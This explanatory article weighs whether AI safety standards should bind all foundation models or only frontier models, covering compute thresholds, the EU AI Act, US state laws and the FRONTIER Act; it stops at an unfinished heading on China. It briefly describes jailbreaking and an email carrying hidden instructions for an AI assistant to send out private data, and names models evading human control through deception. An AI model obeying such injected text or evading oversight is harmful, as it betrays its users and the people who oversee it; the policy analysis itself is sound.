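# Should AI safety standards cover all foundation models or only frontier models?

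## What the question is and where it comes from

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated practice for developing or releasing a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Companies follow some standards voluntarily, and since 2025 the European Union has imposed safety duties on some models by law. Whoever writes a standard has to decide which models it covers. For foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding tools, the choice has mostly been between covering all of them and covering only frontier models, the few most capable at any given time. The full class includes models small enough to run on a portable device.

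### Foundation models and frontier models

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The term covers any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, which means the model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It could do passably on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do.

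Foundation models are so called because, as Bommasani and Liang explained in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a foundation is unfinished and somebody has to build on it before it is useful. They also warned that if many applications rest on the same few models, a flaw in one model can reach all those applications. Large language models are the best-known foundation models, but there are others for images, proteins and computer code.

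*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July 2023 white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, gave the term "frontier model" much of its policy meaning. It started from the Stanford definition of foundation models and defined frontier models as the highly capable ones that could have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mass-producing individually tailored disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Under this definition, frontier models are a minority of foundation models.

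The word "could" in the definition means that it includes models not yet shown to be dangerous. In 2023 the authors did not think that any model in use had capabilities this dangerous. But many of the precautions they wanted, such as testing during training, come before anyone knows what a model can do, so a rule that applied only to models already proven dangerous would come too late. They suggested looking for models that advance the state of the art and, as a first approximation, models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

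The definition of a frontier model excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it identified over 40,000 candidate molecules, including some known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would cover such a system with more targeted rules. But a foundation model that someone could adapt to do the same thing would count as a frontier model.

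The authors did not fully agree on a definition. Some preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, because a regulator could apply that definition without first judging how dangerous a model might be. All conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a law. The term "frontier model" now commonly means a foundation model at or near the top of current capability, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous.

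Governments have added their own terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several, including the "dual-use foundation model" of a 2023 US executive order and the "covered model" of a California bill that the governor vetoed. The EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what others call a foundation model. It imposes stricter duties on a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short.

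### Training compute

Laws that single out the most capable models usually do so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. For most large language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training.

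The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation and adds 4 more. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but this is a small share of the total unless the input is very long relative to the model's size.

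Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a little below the 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method accurate to within 30 per cent. One of the worked examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 million chip-hours, or roughly two weeks on 10,000 chips.

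Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and another with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. Compute also measures risk only indirectly, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

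A model can also change, or pass on its abilities, after the original training. Three terms for this recur in the debate:

- An open-weight release makes a model's trained parameters available for anyone to download, run and alter.
- Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, for example to medical questions or to a company's own documents.
- Distillation is the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model takes over part of the larger one's ability.

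In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Meta had shared LLaMA's parameters with researchers, and others had then leaked them. The resulting model, Alpaca, imitated ChatGPT, but later research suggested that models trained this way do not match the larger model's abilities.

### How a practice becomes a legal duty

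Most safety standards begin as voluntary practices by developers. Anderljung and colleagues sketched how such practices could become binding. Developers try out a practice with academics and civil society groups, and if it works it becomes accepted good practice. National and international standards bodies then write it up as a formal standard, which a legislature or regulator can eventually make compulsory. A supervisory authority can then enforce it by naming offenders, fining them or barring them from the market. The strictest option is a licence, which a developer would need before deploying a model widely, or even before training it.

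The EU has taken these steps in a different order. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says following the code is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not follow it must show compliance by other means, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

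The code is meant as a stopgap until there are harmonised standards, the formal specifications that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. These carry more legal weight, because the law presumes that a provider who meets them has complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Even without these standards, the legal duty is enforceable. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

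### The standards proposed in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four core standards and gave five examples of additional ones.

| Standard | What the developer would do | Models the authors had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test the model for dangerous capabilities, and for how reliably it does what its developer and users intend | Frontier and other foundation models |
| External scrutiny | Give outside auditors and testers enough access, time and resources to examine the model, particularly before release | Frontier and other foundation models |
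| Deployment protocol | Let the assessed risk determine whether and how to release the model, under rules fixed in advance | Frontier and other foundation models |
| Monitoring after release | Repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and update safeguards if the risk has changed | Frontier and other foundation models |
| No large jumps | Limit how far a new model goes beyond the largest one known to be safe | Mainly frontier models |
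| Alignment techniques | Use the best available methods for keeping a model's behaviour in line with its developer's intentions | Mainly frontier models |
| Prediction before training | Use small-scale versions to forecast what the full model will be able to do, and change the plan if the forecast is alarming | Mainly frontier models |
| Internal governance | Set up bodies such as an internal audit function | Mainly frontier models |
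| Security | Protect the model from theft with state-of-the-art measures | Mainly frontier models |

The deployment protocol is the most elaborate of these. If tests show that severe risk is extremely unlikely, the developer may release the model without extra restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer releases the model but monitors it closely for a period, perhaps twelve months. If the model has some severe risks and some safe uses, the developer should add safeguards such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

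As part of monitoring, the paper called for developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. This isn't possible with open-weight models, because nobody can recall parameters that other people have already downloaded. The paper therefore suggested not releasing models openly until doing so appears sufficiently safe.

### How the question arose

The paper argued for regulating frontier models on the grounds that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly. Yet according to its summary, the standards "could include standards relevant to foundation models overall", and developers could also adopt versions of them for the models of the day. The body of the paper goes further and describes the four core standards as appropriate for other foundation models too.

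Their reason was largely that standards specific to the frontier were still at an early stage. They expected these standards to become more demanding as they grew more precise, and to move away from what suits other AI systems. On this view the overlap of 2023 might not last, and the paper does not indicate when it would end or which of the four standards would still apply to everyone.

They supported licensing much more narrowly, only for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Who should follow a practice is a separate question from how strongly the law should enforce it. Someone can, for example, want every developer to test its models and still oppose requiring every developer to apply for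 a licence.

In an appendix on definitions, the authors suggested that a blanket exemption for models trained with less than, say, 10^26 FLOP might be appropriate at first. But they noted that someone could take an openly released model below that threshold and train it further until it crossed. As a possible remedy, they proposed minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. Standards aimed at frontier models might therefore still need some rules for less capable ones.

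The British government publicly narrowed its focus in a similar way. Earlier in 2023 it had created a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed the safe and reliable development of foundation models among its purposes. On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) attributed the change to the potentially significant risks at the frontier, such as more capable cyberattacks and biological threats. A statement to Parliament twelve days later, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), said that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating those risks. British policy still used the broader category, and the same statement mentioned a review of foundation models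 that the competition regulator had published the day before.

Three answers have since emerged: standards for frontier models only, standards for all foundation models, and a common base of duties for every foundation model with stricter duties for the most capable. Their supporters disagree about whether a rule can define the frontier in a way that lasts. They also disagree about the capability lag, the time it takes for an ability that first appears in a leading model to reach smaller, cheaper or open-weight ones, and about regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a model, company or release to avoid a stricter rule. Finally, they disagree about what each standard would cost and achieve if it applied to every foundation model.

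## The case for standards that bind only frontier models

Supporters of frontier-only standards argue that the most capable models pose dangers that other models do not, and that the heaviest duties should apply to those models. Anderljung and colleagues supplied much of the reasoning about risk. They were open to wider standards, but argued that three problems make regulating frontier models fundamentally different from regulating other software and most other AI: the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

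### Why the frontier is different

A developer can forecast a larger model's overall performance fairly well, because the average error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as compute, parameters and data increase. Particular abilities are harder to forecast. As language models grew, several suddenly improved at tasks such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. A foundation model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, so a dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly and go unnoticed.

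Researchers disagree about how real these jumps are. Sceptics argue that they partly reflect strict scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a leap where a more lenient test would show steady progress. But steady progress can still surprise people if nobody is measuring the task.

Users also discover abilities and flaws after release. They found that language models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step, and that a model can do much better with a calculator and a search engine. Customers can also extend a model's abilities by fine-tuning it. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

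Users and researchers have had time to explore what an older or weaker model can do, although older models can still surprise people, as the GPT-3 case shows. Nobody has experience with a model that advances the state of the art. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could have dangerous capabilities, because nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first to have them.

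The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot fully control how a model behaves once people are using it. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals (jailbreaking). Attackers can also hide instructions in text the model will read, such as an email that looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for an AI email assistant to send out its user's private data. Many requests are harmful only in context, since the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. The first problem makes this one worse, because a developer can't design a specific safeguard against an ability it doesn't know the model has.

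Small models can be jailbroken too, but jailbreaking a frontier model can have worse consequences. If a safeguard fails on a model that contains little information about pathogens, the user won't learn much about them.

The third problem, proliferation, begins with a difference in cost. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished model was vastly cheaper. Far more people could therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one. They might get it through an open release, through theft, or from another developer that had reproduced the original. Anderljung and colleagues gave several examples of how long this took:

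- The leak of LLaMA's parameters came within about a week of Meta's announcement of the model.
- DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.
- Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins.

The paper cautioned that these cases were not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or beneficial. Its concern was that a developer may release a model, or lose it to thieves, before anyone knows it is dangerous, and by then criminals and hostile governments may have it. This is an argument for acting when a capability first appears and only a few companies have it.

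The same examples also show a weakness in the frontier-only position. If other developers can match a leading model within months, a rule that applies only at the frontier provides protection for only a limited time, which depends on the capability lag.

Supporters also need to explain why existing rules would not be enough. Many AI rules apply to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, where the users are easy to identify. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules valuable but incomplete, because criminals and hostile states do not operate as regulated businesses. They left narrow but dangerous systems to other rules, partly because someone who builds a model to design toxic compounds has an obvious purpose and is easier to hold liable. The developer of a general model might produce the same ability without intending to or noticing.

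### Proportion

Supporters argue that if the severe risks are concentrated in a few models, the burdens should be too. Sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, made this argument in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill dealt only with "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, so smaller innovators could spend their time building technology instead of dealing with federal red tape.

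In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado objects to broad coverage on two grounds. First, she argues that it acts as a "compliance tax", because developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk would have to write risk frameworks, pay for audits and file reports. Second, she argues that legislators created frontier rules as an exceptional measure for exceptional risks, and that the rules become less targeted as they expand to ordinary models.

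Maldonado does not estimate the size of the tax. The objection about dilution is strongest against a law that would give every foundation model the same duties as the most capable ones, and weaker against a law that requires little of ordinary models.

She also criticizes the current frontier laws. Most use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and she cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that over 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. She warns, too, that efficient training can put a risky model below the threshold. She proposes defining frontier models by capability and updating the definition regularly, which would keep the category small.

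Maldonado thinks other kinds of harm belong in other laws. The frontier statutes define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or damage of a billion dollars or more. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data rarely meet that definition, and they depend heavily on how a system is used. An employer can discriminate by using a modest model to rank job applicants, for example. Maldonado would leave such harms to laws that govern how AI is used, including Colorado's statute on automated decision-making and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. She would let the two sets of laws refer to each other where appropriate, but she does not want the frontier category to become a "catch-all".

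This division of labour works best where a law on use exists and the person using the system is best placed to prevent the harm. It works less well if the fault lies in the model itself and many businesses inherit it, which was one of Bommasani and Liang's worries about foundation models.

### Scarce evaluators

Testing whether a model can help someone build biological weapons takes people who understand both AI and biology. An auditor also needs access to confidential systems and enough independence to report bad news. Supporters of a narrow scope can argue that few people meet these requirements, and that testing harmless models leaves them less time to test dangerous ones.

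The FRONTIER Act allows for a possible shortage of auditors. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", but not until at least a year after the government first licensed one with the capacity to do the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many such organisations existed and whether they could meet demand. The bill would also bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, which could further reduce the number of available auditors.

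These provisions show that the drafters saw a possible shortage of auditors, but not how large it would be or whether it would last. Requiring developers to hire auditors creates demand for them, so wider coverage might increase the supply over several years. A shortage is therefore a better reason to cover frontier models first than to exclude other models permanently. It is also a reason to limit expensive expert testing, but it has little bearing on whether a small developer should publish a page of basic information about its model.

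### Political feasibility

The last argument is that a narrow law can pass. Most developers have less reason to fight a bill that doesn't cover them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the bill imperfect and only a first step, but said Congress needed one that could "actually pass" and become law.

State laws provide some support for this view. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws, and New York narrowed its law in March 2026, before Illinois adopted a similar one. The federal evidence is weaker. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that no AI safety bill appeared to have a critical mass of support in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings about its own technology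 as a "hoax". A bill that covers fewer companies is unlikely to win over opponents who reject any new restriction.

The bill's other main difficulty is that it would preempt, or override, some state laws. According to Roll Call, this has made it unpopular with some AI safety advocates and Democrats. A narrow scope does not resolve that dispute and, in one respect discussed below, intensifies it.

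### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now define a frontier model in much the same way, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained one or begun to. The threshold is high, about 16 times the roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. Reaching it with the same H100 chips at half their peak speed would take about 56 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 100,000 chips.

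SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, has two tiers of rules. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The strictest rules apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, add the results of their risk assessments to their model reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

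According to Maldonado, the New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act had a compute threshold similar to California's, but it also set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and covered some distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions and adopted California's language. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident is stricter than California's.

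Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, uses the same compute threshold. It also requires audits, starting in 2028, whereas the California law relies mainly on what developers publish about themselves.

The three laws are mostly transparency laws, and they cover a small part of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed. A large developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and decides whether to release a model, but it largely sets its own limits. None of the laws requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

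### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as part of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925.

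The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies together. The duties accumulate, so a very large developer has to meet all of them.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added at this tier |
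|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; pay for an independent compliance audit every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register with the government |
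| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess the framework and safeguards, with a report at least every six months |

A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A young company with heavy investment and modest sales could be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California's stricter tier. But a laboratory would stay in the lowest federal tier, however much it spent, if neither it nor its affiliates had revenue.

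The second tier's annual audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. In the third tier, a verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill gives no formula for comparing the two, and much would depend on the regulations the Commerce Department would write and on the verifiers' judgement.

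A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

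The strongest power in the bill applies to every frontier developer, whatever its size. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding of risk. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other breaches.

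The revised text won over some earlier critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, had concerns about the June draft but called the new version "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Purser singled out its auditing provisions and narrower preemption.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, recorded its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced and no further action as of early September. Roll Call reported in mid-September that action before the November elections looked unlikely. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

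### Models just below the line

The main objection to these laws concerns the models they leave out. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under their threshold. European Union law would presume that the model posed systemic risk, because it used nine times the European threshold. Under the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have no duty to test the model for dangerous capabilities, explain its safeguards or report an incident involving it. This would be true even for one of the largest AI companies, since the duties cover only frontier models.

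The federal bill could also prevent states from filling this gap. Its duties apply only to frontier developers, but its preemption clause covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. States could not newly require any of them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, submit that work to outside audits or report related incidents. A state probably could not require basic safety reports from the developer of a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even though no federal law would require them either. Roll Call described the preemption as lasting three years, but the July text sets no end date. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June draft, concluded that that draft's preemption language could also displace the three existing state laws.

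Supporters reply that models below the frontier threshold are still subject to other laws. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. States can also regulate how people and businesses use AI through consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, contract and criminal law, as long as these rules do not impose duties on developers over how they train, evaluate or release models. States could still protect children from harmful AI systems and set rules for their own agencies. A business that used a small model to cheat customers, or to reject tenants because of their race, would face the same law as one that used a frontier model.

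This is a good answer for harms such as fraud and discrimination, where there is usually an identifiable business to sue or prosecute. It is much weaker for catastrophic misuse. Criminal law already forbids building a biological weapon, and a lawsuit or prosecution after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims. In arguing for rules specific to frontier models, Anderljung and colleagues similarly said that controls on legitimate users do little to stop criminals and hostile states.

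The reply therefore depends on whether models below the threshold lack the dangerous capabilities that justify the rules above it. If they do, general law may be enough, but if some of them can give serious help with a weapon, the arguments for testing frontier models apply to them too. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the minimal requirements that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for open releases below the threshold. It would let the Commerce Department raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

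## The case for standards that cover every foundation model

The American frontier laws leave out models just below their threshold and the many smaller models behind everyday products. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators consider this a mistake and want every developer of a foundation model to meet safety standards, whatever the model's size. Their reasons differ, and they disagree about how seriously to take catastrophic risks.

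### Faults that a model passes on

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, applied most of its requirements to high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer would have faced few requirements. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, called for the law to cover these developers. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, released the brief in April 2023 with the support of more than 50 other people and institutions.

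The brief mainly argues that some faults arise before anyone builds a product. A model can absorb prejudices from its training data, or memorise people's phone numbers and medical documents. A recruitment company that adapts the model to rank job applicants can check its rankings for bias, but it usually can't inspect the training data or find out which tests the developer skipped. If the law holds only the recruitment company responsible, the developer can profit from the product without answering for its own choices.

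Gebru and colleagues also criticised an exception that EU governments had proposed. Unless a developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse, it could have avoided its duties by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the model for high-risk purposes. They thought large companies would add a standard disclaimer and leave the risk with customers who had less money and less access to the model.

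This is a strong argument for giving developers some of the responsibility. Gebru and colleagues go too far, though, in claiming that only changes to the model can address these harms, since a business can also fine-tune the model, filter its answers or have a person check its decisions. But the business will do this better if the developer has told it what is in the training data and where the model fails.

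The argument also supports including small models, because the damage from an inherited fault depends on how many products use the model and what they use it for. A fault in a small model that thousands of businesses use can do more harm than the same fault in a large model that few people use. Training compute doesn't measure how many products use a model or for what purpose. But the same reasoning also supports asking less of a developer whose model nobody has built on.

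Rules for developers can't replace rules for products. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argues that AI includes many types of system and that rules should match the harms of each. A chatbot for children, for example, needs different rules from an algorithm that sets grocery prices. Gebru and colleagues would probably agree, since they wanted the law to cover the whole process from data collection to final use.

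### Harms from ordinary models

Many existing harms do not require an especially capable model. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) adds that known harms fall disproportionately on already marginalised groups.

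A duty on developers would help more with some harms than with others. Offenders can make sexual abuse imagery on their own computers with open-weight image generators, which generally take far less compute to train than the leading language models. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data and test the model before release. These steps make abuse harder, although someone with the model's parameters may be able to restore the ability by fine-tuning.

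Developers can do less about fraud. A fraudster needs fluent text or a convincing voice, and a fraudulent message may look much like an honest one. A company that runs a model as a service can watch for suspicious accounts, but it can't monitor people who have downloaded the model.

Models of every size produce unreliable output. A hospital or law firm needs to know how often a product makes mistakes. The developer's test results help but are not enough, because a model that summarises news articles well may still make serious errors with medical records.

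Addressing some of the harms on the *Scientific American* list would require other laws. Wrongful arrests, for instance, have often involved facial recognition systems, many of which are too specialised to count as foundation models. Gebru and colleagues wanted a legal definition broad enough to include facial analysis and even statistical models that a government could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. Their proposal therefore covered more than what most people call foundation models.

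The American frontier laws deal only with catastrophic risks. To bring fraud or discrimination under them, legislators would have to widen the definition of harm as well as cover more models.

### Deciding before the risks are known

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that identifying risks in advance is "far from straightforward", which was one of their reasons for caution about the next leading models. Supporters of wider coverage can argue that the same uncertainty justifies caution about all foundation models.

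Gebru and colleagues pointed out that nobody can imagine every use of an adaptable model, which makes it hard to judge the risk of each use. But every foundation model has training data, design choices and test results that its developer can examine before release. A standard could require all developers to examine these, and use the findings to determine which models need closer attention.

Uncertainty about every model doesn't make every model equally likely to be dangerous, which weakens this argument. Suppose that one in 20 frontier models and one in 10,000 other models had a serious dangerous capability. Ten frontier models would include 0.5 dangerous ones on average, and 1,000 other models would include 0.1. Testing the other models would take 100 times as many tests and find a fifth as many dangerous models. But a regulator who ignored them would miss one-sixth of all the dangerous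 models.

These proportions are invented, and the real ones depend on how quickly capabilities spread to smaller models. Still, the example supports a cheap check on every model more than expensive testing of every model. The check helps only if it can detect warning signs, but Gebru and colleagues warned that no settled evaluation method captured the full range of harms.

### Objections to the word "frontier"

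Other critics object to the term "frontier" itself. In *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Helfrich (2024) urged readers to reject it. Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies have used the image of the frontiersman to present themselves as accountable to no law. These critics worry that the word directs attention to speculative dangers and gives a few companies too much influence over what governments discuss.

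*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that adopted the word "frontier", along with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The British government also used it for the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the term's origins, quotes Jack Stilgoe, a participant who thought Britain had missed a chance to lead on regulation and left too much to the AI industry.

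Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues ask who defines the agenda of frontier AI and who controls the means of producing it, which they consider deeper questions than those about unexpected capabilities. In *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, Jernite (2026) argues that talk of a single frontier implies that bigger models are better and that a few companies should build them. Jernite also thinks companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do, including how threatening they are. Jernite wants regulators to look at who controls data and computing power. Jernite works for Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and so has an interest in the debate.

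The American state laws partly support the complaint about corporate influence, because they let large developers set most of their own limits. But they also impose duties on those developers and exempt smaller competitors. A costly rule for every model could suit the largest companies better, since they can most easily afford to comply. Concern about corporate influence is therefore a reason to examine who writes a standard and what it requires, but it doesn't settle how many models the standard should cover.

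The charge of speculation was stronger in 2023, when even Anderljung and colleagues did not consider any existing model that dangerous. But regulators have to speculate to some extent if they want to act before a disaster. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead, provided people stay modest about their predictions and consider only futures they can understand reasonably well from what is known now.

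Replacing the word "frontier" would also leave the question of scope open. The AI Act, for example, singles out the most capable models under a different name. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) keeps the word but defines it by capability, with no compute threshold, and includes agents and robots built on the models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* sensibly argues that "frontier" is useful for discussing the most advanced models, but that AI governance should not deal only with them.

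### The European Parliament's proposal

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a law that would cover foundation models generally, not only frontier models. The Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the proceedings, records 499 votes in favour of its amendments, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The amendments included a new Article 28b for foundation models. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explained that the article applied to the models' providers but not their users, who could still have duties under other parts of the Act.

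Under the text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted, a provider had to meet the following duties whether it sold the model, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence:

- Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any risks that remained.
- Use only datasets with appropriate controls, and examine the sources for suitability and bias.
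- Achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for these during development.
- Reduce the energy and other resources the model used, and make its energy consumption measurable.
- Write technical documents and clear instructions so that businesses using the model could meet their own legal duties, and keep the documents for ten years.
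- Set up a quality management system.
- Register the model in an EU database.

Providers of foundation models for generative AI also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The repeated use of "appropriate" allowed some flexibility. A university and a large company would have faced the same wording, but the company might have had to do much more to satisfy it. However, a small developer could not easily have told how much was enough, and a large one could have argued that whatever it already did was appropriate.

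Article 28b required a provider to document the risks it could not remove. But unlike the deployment protocol that Anderljung and colleagues proposed a month later, it did not specify a level of remaining risk at which the provider had to withhold the model. That would be a serious omission for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Some people who worried about extreme risks also wanted broad coverage. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which had called in March for a pause in training the most powerful systems, recommended that the Act's rules on general-purpose AI cover both foundation models and generative systems. Article 28b never became law because the final Act replaced it with two levels of duties.

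### China's rules for public services

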